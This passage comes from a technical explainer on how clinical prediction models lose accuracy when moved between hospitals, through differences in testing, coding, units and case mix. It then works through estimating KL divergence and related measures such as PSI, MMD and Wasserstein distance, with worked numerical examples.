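A model can therefore gain accuracy from the mere presence or absence of a value, which statisticians call informative missingness. The gain depends on local habits. In this invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis, but hospital B orders a lactate test far more freely:

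| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 200 | 800 |
| Sepsis among those tested | 40 (20%) | 48 (6%) |
| Patients not tested | 800 | 200 |
| Sepsis among those not tested | 10 (1.3%) | 2 (1%) |

Suppose hospital A measures lactate in 20% of patients and hospital B in 80%, and the risk among tested patients is 20% at A and 6% at B. A model from A that relied on the presence of a lactate value would give tested patients at B more than three times their true risk. Jeanselme and colleagues call this clinical presence shift, which they define as a difference only in the observation process, with the same distribution of underlying health in both places. It is both covariate shift and concept shift, because it changes the recorded covariates and the risk of a patient with given recorded covariates. Hospital B could detect the difference in testing by comparing records, but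 it would need outcomes to detect the difference in risk. Even the difference in testing would be harder to see if an analyst had filled in the missing values with averages before the comparison.

The evidence is mixed on whether hiding testing patterns from a model helps it stay accurate at a new hospital. In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) trained neural networks at one hospital system and tested them at another, with and without an indicator of whether staff had taken each measurement. The indicators slightly improved the identification of sepsis from complete intensive care stays, but the model without them did slightly better at hourly predictions, which are closer to real use. They also note that in a 2019 public competition to predict sepsis, scores dropped substantially at a hospital system whose data the entrants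 had never seen. Scores dropped more for entries that used elaborate features based on which measurements were missing.

At the Boston hospital, patients who went on to do well had fewer tests if they arrived on a weekend. Jeanselme and colleagues trained some models on weekday admissions and others on weekend admissions, then evaluated both on the same weekend patients. The weekday and weekend models differed in C-index, a measure similar to AUROC for survival times, by 0.016 when they ignored testing patterns and by 0.011 when they used them as inputs. With standard deviations of about 0.01, this is no evidence that ignoring testing patterns makes a model easier to move, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

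Testing practice also determines which patients receive a usable prediction. Epic's second sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded from their published AUROCs patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare and 30.1% at Michigan.

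### Different codes for the same thing

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, trained a boosted-tree model at the University of Kansas Medical Center to predict kidney injury within 48 hours, then tested it at five other US health systems. AUROC for moderate-to-severe injury was 0.81 in Kansas and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere. Although all six systems had converted their records to a common format, only 1,933 of the 38,920 variables in the Kansas data existed at all six.

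The second most important variable in the Kansas model was a code for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. This code was absent at all five other systems, which recorded the drug at different levels of detail in RxNorm, the standard US vocabulary for medicines. In Kansas, patients given vancomycin had at least 1.8 times the odds of kidney injury. Elsewhere, the model presumably treated patients on vancomycin as if they had never received it. Blood glucose had a similar problem, because some systems more often recorded it under a code for laboratory tests and others under a code for test strips.

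A missing code is easy to spot when comparing covariates between hospitals, because its frequency drops to zero. But the size of that difference reflects record-keeping, and the patients may be much the same. Subtler differences in coding are harder to interpret. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025) notes that coders may record only the presenting complaint for an emergency visit but list chronic diseases for an inpatient. A hospital with fewer diabetes codes may therefore have just as many patients with diabetes.

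Coding can also change within a hospital. American hospitals switched from the ICD-9 system of diagnosis codes to ICD-10 in October 2015. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) compared the yearly distributions of MIMIC-IV data from 2008 to 2019. The years formed two clusters, before and after the switch, even though the researchers had grouped both sets of codes into the same broad chapters. The performance of mortality models changed in a similar pattern.

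This gives some hope that covariates alone can reveal a loss of accuracy, but there were only 12 yearly data points, and anonymisation made each admission date uncertain by up to a year. The models may also have been unusually sensitive to changes in coding because they used diagnosis codes from the same admission, the practice that Ramadan and colleagues criticise.

### The same value with a different meaning

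Concept shift can occur even when two hospitals record a covariate in the same way. Song and colleagues refitted their model at each health system and compared the results. When they left out creatinine and urea, the standard blood tests of kidney function, haemoglobin had opposite associations with moderate-to-severe kidney injury in Kansas and at one of the other systems, and no significant association at the remaining four.

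The researchers found a possible explanation in recorded haemoglobin, which differed systematically between the two systems for patients who developed moderate-to-severe injury but not for those with mild injury. Only about 2% of patients at each system had moderate-to-severe injury. If their haemoglobin differed by 1 gram per decilitre and everyone else's was the same, the overall averages would differ by only 0.02 grams per decilitre. The association between haemoglobin and injury could therefore reverse while average haemoglobin stayed almost the same.

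Song and colleagues conclude that differences in risk factors between populations cause the loss of accuracy. They show that the refitted models differ, but not how much of the difference is biological. Differences in treatment, testing and coding can all change an association. When two variables are correlated, boosted-tree models may also differ by chance in which one they use.

### Several causes at once

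*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports an extreme case. Eniolade took 400 records from a hospital in Vellore, India, trained five kinds of model to recognise chronic kidney disease, and applied them to 97 Boston patients from a demonstration extract of MIMIC-IV. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out Indian patients, but between 0.48 and 0.58 on the Boston patients, which is close to chance. Eniolade presents this as a stress test, not a validation.

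The prevalence of kidney disease was 62.5% in the Indian dataset and 23.7% in the Boston data. The Boston data lacked seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite, swollen feet and several urine findings, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. The outcome labels in the Indian dataset were diagnoses supplied for each patient, whereas Eniolade labelled the Boston patients using their estimated kidney filtration rate, which is calculated from creatinine, age and sex.

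A change in prevalence alone cannot explain the large drop in AUROC, because it would not change how the model ranks patients. The missing inputs removed information, but creatinine was still available, and ranking the Boston patients by creatinine alone should have nearly reproduced their labels.

For logistic regression, predicted risks differed from observed frequencies by 0.76 on average. When 24% of patients have the disease, a gap that large arises if the model gives nearly everyone a risk close to 100%, which leaves it hardly able to rank them. The Boston patients had all been ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so they may have resembled the Indian patients with kidney disease more than those without it. A mismatch in units or definitions could have had the same effect. The study cannot separate these explanations because it had only 23 cases of disease and so many things changed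 at once. The hospital would have known from the seven empty columns that something was wrong, but not which problem mattered most.

### Which causes appear in the covariates

The table gives the likely result if a hospital compares its covariates with those of the source hospital before it has any outcomes.

| Cause | Would the comparison show it? |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | No |
| Information leak | Only if the hospital uses live records; two archives can look alike |
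| Different outcome definition or scoring method | No |
| Different treatment of similar patients | No, unless treatments are among the covariates |
| Different case mix | Yes, if the hospital records the characteristics that differ |
| Different prevalence | Weakly, unless its causes are among the covariates |
| Different units | Yes, clearly |
| Small bias in a device or assay | Yes, but it can look like a real difference in health |
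| Different testing practice | Yes, if the comparison includes which values are missing; the change in risk stays hidden |
| Different coding | Usually, but the difference may exaggerate how much the patients differ |
| Changed association with the outcome | Hardly or not at all |

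## How is the difference in one covariate, such as BMI, measured?

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a covariate's whole distribution differs between two hospitals. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Comparing averages is simplest, but two hospitals with the same average BMI can have very different numbers of severely underweight and severely obese patients.

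### KL divergence for categories

Take a covariate with a few categories, such as admission type. If P(x) is the share of patients in category x at one hospital and Q(x) is the share at the other, then

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

In words, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares for each category, then average these logarithms, weighting each category by its share at the first hospital. With the shares of surgical patients given earlier, 72% in AUMCdb and 19% in eICU,

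KL(AUMCdb||eICU) = 0.72 log(0.72/0.19) + 0.28 log(0.28/0.81) = 0.66

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Some authors use base-2 logarithms and report bits; one nat is 1.44 bits.

*Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) uses likelihood to explain the number as a measure of how well one distribution accounts for data that came from another. Suppose an analyst receives a stack of AUMCdb records without the name of the database, and initially considers AUMCdb and eICU equally likely sources. Each record's admission type multiplies the odds in favour of AUMCdb by e^0.66, or 1.9, on average, so seven records would typically bring the odds to about 100 to 1.

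### BMI and age as normal distributions

For a continuous covariate, probability densities replace the shares and an integral replaces the sum:

KL(P||Q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x)) dx

If both distributions are normal, the integral has an exact solution, which appears in Röver and Friede (2016), *Discrete approximation of a mixture distribution via restricted divergence*. With means μ and standard deviations σ, it is

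KL(P||Q) = ½ [(μP − μQ)²/σQ² + σP²/σQ² + log(σQ²/σP²) − 1]

The first term measures the distance between the means, and the rest depends only on the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose BMI has a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 5 at the source hospital, and a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 6 at the target. Then

KL(source||target) = ½ [9/36 + 25/36 + log(36/25) − 1] = 0.155 nats

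KL(target||source) = ½ [9/25 + 36/25 + log(25/36) − 1] = 0.218 nats

The same formula gives smaller values for a modest difference in age:

| Covariate | Source mean (SD) | Target mean (SD) | Source to target | Target to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 27 (5) | 30 (6) | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Age | 65 (15) | 60 (17) | 0.058 | 0.073 |

An analyst with unlabelled records from the source hospital would need about 30 BMI values, or about 80 ages, to reach odds of 100 to 1.

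When the standard deviations are equal and the means are c standard deviations apart, the formula reduces to c²/2. KL is therefore 0.005 when the means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, 0.125 when they differ by half, and 0.5 when they differ by one standard deviation.

### Which direction answers which question

KL(target||source) averages over the target's patients. It is large when the target often admits patients of a kind the source rarely saw, which is usually what a hospital wants to know before it imports a model. In the BMI example, 4.8% of the target's patients have a BMI above 40, compared with 0.5% of the source's. These patients are one reason KL(target||source) is higher than KL(source||target).

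KL(source||target) averages over the source hospital's patients, so it is large if much of the training data describes patients whom the target hospital rarely admits. That data may be wasted, but a large value doesn't mean that the training data lacks patients like the target's.

KL divergence can differ greatly between its two directions. Suppose a fifth of the target hospital's patients are over 80, the source hospital had no patients over 80, and the hospitals are otherwise identical. KL(target||source) is infinite, because the target has patients in an age range where the source had none. KL(source||target) is only log(1/0.8), or about 0.22.

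For normal distributions, the direction in which Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is calculated matters less when the difference is small. A theorem in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) gives the largest possible divergence in one direction for a given divergence in the other. If the divergence is 0.155 in one direction, it can't exceed 0.283 in the other. If it is 0.01, the limit is 0.0115.

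### Estimating KL from patient records

An analyst has to estimate KL from hospital records because the true distributions are unknown. The normal formula needs only means and standard deviations, which hospitals can share without sharing records, but it can miss large differences when the data aren't normal. Hartung and Khatova (2024), in *Information-theoretic evaluation of covariate distributions models*, fitted a joint normal distribution to the age, weight and height of Americans in a national survey. The fitted distribution had the same means, variances and correlations as the data, yet the KL divergence between them was 1.12 nats, about seven times the BMI difference above. The survey probably included many children, whose height and weight rise steeply with age and then level off, and a normal distribution cannot reproduce that pattern.

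A histogram avoids assuming that the covariate is normally distributed. The analyst divides the covariate's range into the same bins for both hospitals, counts the patients in each bin, and applies the formula for categories. Wide bins hide differences within them. If the analyst splits BMI only at 30, the usual threshold for obesity, 27% of source patients and 50% of target patients fall in the upper bin. KL drops from 0.155 to 0.106 in one direction and from 0.218 to 0.114 in the other.

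Narrow bins inflate the estimate, because small counts differ by chance. In *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) recommend an expected count of at least 5 in every bin, and preferably 10. For skewed data, they prefer bins with equal numbers of observations to bins of equal width. They also suggest repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins. Their advice is for credit-risk models, but it applies equally to patients.

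Kernel density estimation replaces the bins with a smooth density for each hospital, made by placing a small bell curve over each patient's value and averaging the curves. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues used it to compare patients at six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver (*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, 2026). They combined the covariates and the outcome into one distribution, rather than measuring each covariate separately, and calculated KL from the training hospital to the test hospital.

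The result depends on the width of the bell curves. If they are too narrow, a source patient with an unusual value may fall in a gap where the target's estimated density is almost zero, and that one patient can dominate the average. If they are too wide, the two populations look more alike than they are. For example, if each bell curve had a standard deviation of 3 BMI units, KL(source||target) between the smoothed distributions would be 0.118 instead of 0.155, however many patients the hospitals had.

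Nearest-neighbour estimation does without an explicit density curve. For a single covariate, the estimator in *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) is approximately

KL(P||Q) ≈ (1/n) Σ log(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + log(m/(n − 1))

Here n and m are the numbers of patients at the first and second hospitals. For each patient i at the first hospital, ρᵢ is the distance to the closest other patient there, and νᵢ is the distance to the closest patient at the second hospital. Where the second hospital has few similar patients, νᵢ is much larger than ρᵢ, which raises the estimate. The last term corrects for the different sample sizes.

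This method fails when patients share the same value. For example, if two source patients both have a recorded BMI of 27.4, each has ρ = 0, which makes the ratio infinite. Hartung and Khatova removed duplicates before applying the method to combinations of covariates. If age is recorded in whole years, almost every value would have duplicates, so it is better to treat each year, or group of years, as a category. The estimates can also be slightly negative, and Hartung and Khatova interpret negative estimates as zero.

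### Skewed laboratory values and empty bins

Most patients have a bilirubin (a marker of liver function) within a narrow range, but a few have values many times higher. Taking logarithms often makes such a distribution closer to normal. This can change the estimated KL divergence a great deal, although the true divergence stays the same if both hospitals' values go through the same reversible conversion.

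For example, suppose the logarithm of bilirubin is normal at both hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the medians are 0.6 and 0.8 milligrams per decilitre. Applied to the logarithms, the normal formula gives the true KL, which is 0.065 in both directions. Applied to the means and standard deviations of the raw values, it gives 0.104 in one direction and 0.163 in the other. Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst also needs a rule for results that the laboratory reports as "below the detection limit".

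Some bins for high laboratory values also tend to be empty. If a bin contains source patients but no target patients, KL(source||target) is infinite, by the convention in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Such a bin can occur by chance in any finite sample. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) therefore describes the plain histogram estimate as having infinite bias, and proposes smoothing it by adding a small constant to the second distribution's counts, here the target's.

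The choice of constant can change the result considerably. With 20 bins and 500 patients per hospital, a bin containing five source patients and no target patients contributes 0.016 nats if the analyst adds 1 to each target count, but 0.062 nats if the analyst adds 0.01. The second figure is larger than the entire source-to-target difference in age in the earlier example. Merging the empty bin with its neighbour avoids the choice but loses some detail in the tail.

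### Unit errors and missing values

If two hospitals report creatinine in units that differ by a factor of 88, and the logarithm of creatinine has a standard deviation of 0.6, the unit difference produces a KL divergence of about 28 nats. An error that affects only some values is harder to notice. If 2% of the target's values are in the wrong unit, KL(source||target) rises by only about 0.02 nats, while KL(target||source) may be infinite before smoothing.

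These problems are common. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which describes an international kidney disease dataset, reports up to six units for creatinine. Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, pooled laboratory results from 55 US data partners and found that 41% of the records lacked units. They filled in units for 78% of these records by checking which unit made a partner's values resemble the other partners' values.

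Such a method can hide some of the difference that the analyst wants to measure. The risk is small for creatinine, because a change of unit can multiply its values by 88, and no two real populations differ that much. The risk is greater for haemoglobin, because a reading in grams per decilitre is only about 1.6 times the same reading in millimoles per litre, so an anaemic population could be mistaken for one recorded in a different unit.

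The analyst also has to decide how to handle missing values. If they are dropped, the comparison covers only tested patients, who may be sicker at a hospital that orders fewer tests. Giving missing values their own category keeps the information about who was tested. In the earlier lactate example, the difference in testing (20% of patients against 80%) gives a KL of 0.83 on its own, even if the recorded lactate values have identical distributions. This contribution is best reported separately, because it measures testing practice.

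Hartung and Khatova found that models of covariate distributions gave nearly the same KL divergence with up to 30% of the data missing. But in one of their two tests they deleted values completely at random, and in the other they deleted only organ weights of laboratory mice. Gaps in hospital records are rarely completely random. If one hospital has no data on a covariate, its distribution there can't be estimated, and filling in typical values from the other hospital would make the two populations look falsely similar.

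### How much divergence arises by chance

Two random samples from the same hospital never have identical histograms, so the estimated KL between them is above zero. With k bins and samples of n and m patients, Karasan and Hekimoğlu show that the estimate approximately follows

½ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(k − 1)

where χ²(k − 1) is a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The average is (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m). With 20 bins and 500 patients per hospital, that is 9.5 × 0.004 = 0.038, and one comparison in 20 would exceed 0.060 by chance.

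An estimate of 0.058 would therefore be weak evidence of any difference. The age difference in the example, whose true KL is 0.058, could still be detected, because noise adds to a real difference and the estimate would typically be between 0.09 and 0.10. Subtracting the average noise, 0.038, roughly corrects the estimate. With 5,000 patients per hospital, the noise would average only 0.004.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples with 10 bins. The average KL was 0.0091, close to the predicted 0.0090. Those figures fit samples of 1,000, although the paper reports a sample size of 500. The approximation was worse for small samples. With 200 observations in each sample, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of up to 7.1%. They recommend at least 400 observations in the smaller sample.

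A permutation baseline avoids this approximation. The analyst pools the patients from both hospitals, shuffles the hospital labels, and recalculates KL with the same bins and smoothing. Repeating this 1,000 times shows which KL values would arise by chance if the two hospitals had the same distribution. If only 10 of the 1,000 shuffled values are at least as high as the real one, chance is unlikely to explain the observed difference.

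*Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a similar check on real health records, after compressing each record to 100 numbers. It compares each site with a random sample of the same size from all the data. The random samples had much lower KL divergence from the overall distribution than the sites did, so small sample sizes could not explain the differences between sites.

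A bootstrap interval shows how precise the estimated difference is. The analyst draws patients with replacement from each hospital's own records, recalculates KL, and repeats this many times. The simplest interval is the middle 95% of the results, but for KL it is too high, because each redraw adds noise to that already in the data. If two identical hospitals had 500 patients each, the original estimate with 20 bins would average 0.038 instead of 0, and the redrawn estimates would average about 0.076. The analyst can estimate the added noise as the gap between the original estimate and the average redrawn estimate, then subtract it from the interval twice, once for each round of sampling.

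Drawing with replacement also creates duplicates, which nearest-neighbour estimation can't handle. Hartung and Khatova instead drew 1,000 smaller subsamples without replacement and adjusted for their size. Their rule gives subsamples of 100 for a hospital with 1,000 patients. Whichever method analysts use, they should shuffle or redraw whole patients, not single measurements, because one patient with a long stay can contribute hundreds of values.

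### Other measures of the same difference

*Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 metrics for comparing distributions in medical data. The table shows five common measures applied to the BMI and age examples.

| Measure | What it detects | BMI | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference | Different averages | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic | The largest gap between cumulative shares | 0.23 | 0.13 |
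| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Any difference, on a scale from 0 to 0.69 | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| Wasserstein distance | How far values would have to move | 3.0 kg/m² | 5.0 years |
| Population stability index (PSI) | Any difference, with great weight on rare values | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The standardised mean difference, or Cohen's d, is the difference between two hospitals' averages divided by a pooled standard deviation. It is easy to interpret but misses differences in spread. If two hospitals have the same average temperature but one has twice the standard deviation, because it treats more patients with fever and more with hypothermia, the standardised mean difference is zero. If both distributions are normal, the KL divergence is 0.32 in one direction and 0.81 in the other.

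The K-S statistic compares the shares of source and target patients below each possible value and takes the largest gap. For BMI, the gap is largest near 30, with 73% of source patients and 50% of target patients below that value. Rare extreme values have little effect on the statistic. If 1% of creatinine values are 88 times too high, the statistic can rise by at most 0.01.

That error would greatly increase the Wasserstein distance. *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* defines this distance as the minimum "cost" of turning one distribution into the other, which for one covariate is the smallest average distance that patients' values would have to move. If the affected patients' true creatinine averaged 1 milligram per decilitre, the error would add 0.87 milligrams per decilitre to the distance. The distance is in the covariate's units, so distances for BMI and age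 can be compared only after rescaling, for example by dividing each by the source's standard deviation.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each hospital's distribution with an equal mixture of the two and averages the results. The mixture has patients wherever either hospital does, so empty bins never make the divergence infinite. It is somewhat less sensitive than KL and PSI in small samples. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's tests with 200 observations per sample, it detected a real difference 27% of the time, compared with 32% for the other two.

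The population stability index (PSI) is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Banks use it to monitor credit-scoring models, and *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out their rules of thumb. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change. By these rules, the BMI difference is substantial and the age difference is small.

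However, the cut-offs don't account for sample size or the number of bins. With 20 bins and 500 patients per hospital, PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance in about one comparison in six. With 200 patients per hospital, it would exceed 0.25 equally often.

One rare bin can also dominate PSI. For example, a bin that holds 0.1% of the source's patients and 2% of the target's adds 0.057. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) treats this sensitivity as a source of false alarms, but it may be useful in a hospital, because a rare bin of patients with very high lactate may account for many of the deaths.

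### Why a tiny p-value can accompany a tiny difference

The K-S statistic comes with a significance test, whose p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two distributions were the same. The p-value depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the gap. With 200 patients per hospital, the gap must exceed about 0.136 to be significant at the 5% level, so the 0.133 gap in the age example would not be significant, even though the average ages are five years apart.

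With 100,000 patients per hospital, a gap of 0.006 is enough. A shift in average BMI of less than 0.1 would produce that gap, which is about 200 grams of body weight for a person 1.7 metres tall. The corresponding KL divergence is about 0.0001.

Because large intensive care databases contain so many patients, most covariates show statistically significant differences between them. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of databases. MIMIC-IV and eICU had the most covariates with significant differences but the fewest with medium or large ones. A useful report gives the size of each difference with an interval, and uses the p-value only to check that chance could not easily have produced the difference.

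### A published value for bilirubin

*An Adversarial Domain Separation Framework for Septic Shock Early Prediction* (Khoshnevisan and Chi, 2020) compared records from 2013 to 2015 at Christiana Care in Delaware and the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, and reported a KL divergence of 1.39 for bilirubin. If the unit is nats, two normal distributions with equal spread would need averages 1.7 standard deviations apart to produce that value, which would be a remarkable difference between two general health systems.

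Khoshnevisan and Chi attribute the result to different patient populations, and note that African American patients made up 22.5% of patients at Christiana Care and about 2% at Mayo. That difference alone can explain only a small part of the result. If bilirubin had the same distribution at both systems among African American patients, and likewise among everyone else, the KL divergence for bilirubin could be no larger than the KL divergence for the racial mix, by a rule that Röver and Friede give for combining KL divergences. This upper limit is 0.36 nats (0.52 bits) from Christiana Care to Mayo, and half as much in the other direction.

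Differences in age, illness and testing practice could add to this. Laboratory values arrived every 38 hours on average at Mayo and every 48 hours at Christiana Care, and doctors don't order bilirubin for every patient. Sparse bins in the upper tail could also have inflated the estimate. Khoshnevisan and Chi don't explain how they estimated the figure or how large it would be by chance, so it is unclear how much of the 1.39 reflects differences between the patients.

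## How are pairs of covariates and whole records compared?

A KL divergence for a single covariate, like the one for bilirubin, doesn't measure how covariates vary together. Two hospitals can have the same distributions of temperature and heart rate, even though patients with fever tend to have fast heart rates at only one of them.

### Two meanings of "pairwise"

Researchers use "pairwise" in two senses. One refers to the joint distribution of two covariates within a hospital, which gives the share of patients with each combination of values. If both covariates are categorical, this is a cross-tabulation, and the KL formula for categories applies to its cells.

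The other sense is comparing hospitals two at a time, which produces a table of distances. Each entry in the table below is KL(target||source) for age. Hospitals A and B are the source and target from the earlier age example. Hospital C treats older patients, with a mean age of 72 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.073 | 0.237 |
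| B | 0.058 | 0 | 0.453 |
| C | 0.465 | 1.134 | 0 |

The bottom row has the highest values because C's records include few of the younger patients whom A and B treat. The last column is lower because A and B have both treated many patients like C's. Judged by age alone, models trained at A or B suit C better than a model trained at C suits A or B.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) compared 12 eICU hospitals, which gives 132 pairs of source and target hospitals. Each hospital appears in 22 of these, so a single unusual hospital affects a sixth of the pairs.

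An analyst can turn the table of distances into a map if the distance is the same in both directions. *Data-driven discovery of changes in clinical code usage over time* does this for months instead of hospitals, using two English databases. It measures the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence) between the joint distributions of each pair of months. Multidimensional scaling then plots each month as a point so that the distances between points match those in the table as closely as possible. A map of hospitals would show clusters and outliers in the same way.

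The difference between a hospital's own data at two dates is a useful baseline for judging how much it differs from other hospitals. *Temporal Variability in Diagnosis Code Distributions Across Extraction Time Points* compares each facility's diagnosis codes with those in its own 2023 data extraction. Estimates of the Jensen-Shannon distance from small samples tend to be too high, although both papers describe the distance as largely or wholly unaffected by sample size. Their description is true of the distance between the underlying distributions.

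### The same covariates in different combinations

Suppose temperature and heart rate are normal at two hospitals and standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at both. Their correlation is 0.6 at the first hospital and 0 at the second. Every single-covariate measure is then zero, but the joint distributions differ. Counting a value as high if it is more than one standard deviation above average, the shares of patients are:

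| | First hospital (correlation 0.6) | Second hospital (correlation 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Only temperature high | 8.6% | 13.3% |
| Only heart rate high | 8.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither high | 75.5% | 70.8% |

The first hospital has almost three times as many patients with both a fever and a fast heart rate. The KL divergence between the two columns is 0.050 nats. Four cells hide most of the difference, though. For the full normal distributions,

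KL(first||second) = −½ log(1 − 0.6²) = 0.223 nats

It is 0.339 in the other direction. A model that adds the two covariates would also produce scores with a 26% larger standard deviation at the first hospital.

To measure how much relationships between covariates matter in real data, Hartung and Khatova fitted separate distributions to age, weight and height in the American survey and treated the three as independent. The KL divergence from the real data to this model was 1.30 nats, worse than the 1.12 for a joint normal distribution. Approximating the relationships between covariates was therefore more useful than approximating each covariate's own distribution.

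### Why single-covariate values don't add up

The chain rule splits a joint divergence into parts:

KL(x₁ and x₂) = KL(x₁) + average KL(x₂ given x₁)

The last term compares x₂ between the two hospitals among patients with the same x₁, then averages over the first hospital's patients. In the example, the temperature term is zero. Among patients whose temperature is one standard deviation above average, heart rate averages 0.6 at the first hospital and 0 at the second. Averaging such comparisons over all temperatures gives the total of 0.223.

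A second version separates the covariates' own distributions, or marginals, from their dependence:

KL(x₁ and x₂) = KL(x₁) + KL(x₂) + dependence term

Hartung and Khatova derive the dependence term from a theorem that any joint density is the product of its marginal densities and a copula, a function that describes only how the covariates move together. The term is the average log ratio of the two hospitals' copulas. It is zero if the covariates are independent at both hospitals, but otherwise can be positive or negative.

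Adding up single-covariate values leaves this term out, so the total can be too high or too low. For example, suppose the correlation between haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) is 0.9 at both hospitals, and each covariate's standard deviation is also the same at both. If both averages are half a standard deviation higher at the target, each covariate has a KL of 0.125, for a total of 0.25. The joint KL is only 0.132, because the shift in haemoglobin already accounts for most of the shift in haematocrit.

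If haemoglobin is half a standard deviation higher and haematocrit half a standard deviation lower, the separate KLs still add up to 0.25, but the joint KL is 2.5. Patients with high haemoglobin and low haematocrit are very rare at the source hospital, and a hospital where they are common probably uses a different instrument.

The chain rule also applies when one of the variables is the outcome:

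KL(x and y) = KL(x) + average KL(y given x)

The first term measures covariate shift and the second measures concept shift. Bertsimas and colleagues split the density ratio in the same way, into a "covariate weight" and a "concept weight".

The second part is easy to overlook in a joint total because joint KL gives no extra weight to the differences that matter most for prediction. If every patient's risk of death rose from 5.5%, the rate in eICU, to 15.8%, the rate in AUMCdb, this would add only 0.070 nats, less than a modest difference in BMI adds.

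### Normal distributions and smoothed densities

For d covariates with a joint normal distribution at each hospital, the formula for one covariate becomes

KL(P||Q) = ½ [(μP − μQ)ᵀ ΣQ⁻¹ (μP − μQ) + tr(ΣQ⁻¹ΣP) + log(det ΣQ / det ΣP) − d]

μ is the list of covariate means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds each covariate's variance and the covariance of every pair. The first term is the squared distance between the means, adjusted for spread and correlation. Its square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (2026) uses in place of KL to compare sets of medical data. The trace (tr) and determinant (det) terms compare the covariates' spreads and correlations between the hospitals.

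The number of quantities to estimate rises quickly with the number of covariates. With 14 covariates, there are 14 means and 105 variances and covariances. The estimated KL between two samples of 500 patients from the same hospital would average about 0.24, slightly more than the true value in the correlation example.

Published summaries usually omit covariances. When Bertsimas and colleagues needed the covariate distribution of a population known only from a meta-analysis, they took the means and standard deviations from the published studies and assumed the same covariances as in their training data. This assumption rules out the kind of difference in the correlation example, and it can imply correlations above 1, which are impossible. If two covariates have standard deviations of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 in the training data, but standard deviations of 0.7 in the new population, their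 correlation there would have to be 1.22. Assuming equal correlations instead would avoid these impossible values.

Bertsimas and colleagues compared their surgical cohorts with one another by applying kernel density estimation to patient records, which smooths the data by placing a bell curve around each patient's values. This becomes much less reliable as covariates are added, because patients become sparse. If covariates are independent and normally distributed, 38% of patients are within half a standard deviation of the average on one covariate, but only 0.05% are that close on all of eight. The study combined seven covariates with the outcome, and its cohorts had between 70 and 1,058 patients, so many of the estimated densities must have depended heavily on the width chosen for the bell curves.

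This width can greatly change how much a single covariate adds to the divergence. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, 20 of the 157 patients who had surgery alone had cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, compared with none of the 165 at the University of Graz. Without smoothing, the KL divergence from Johns Hopkins to Graz is infinite. With smoothing, if the covariate is coded as 0 or 1, it contributes about 1.2 nats when the bell curve's standard deviation is 0.2 and about 6 nats when it is 0.1. Bertsimas and colleagues used the same width for every comparison, so the ranking of cohort pairs is more meaningful than the values themselves.

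### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups of patients without estimating densities. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two patients. The Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as their covariates move apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²)

The width h determines how quickly similarity falls. As *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) sets out, the squared MMD is

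MMD² = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

If the hospitals have the same distribution, patients are on average as similar to those at the other hospital as to those at their own, and the terms cancel. In the correlation example, with h set to 1.66, average similarity is 0.600 within the first hospital, 0.581 within the second and 0.585 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.600 + 0.581 − 2 × 0.585, which is about 0.010 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

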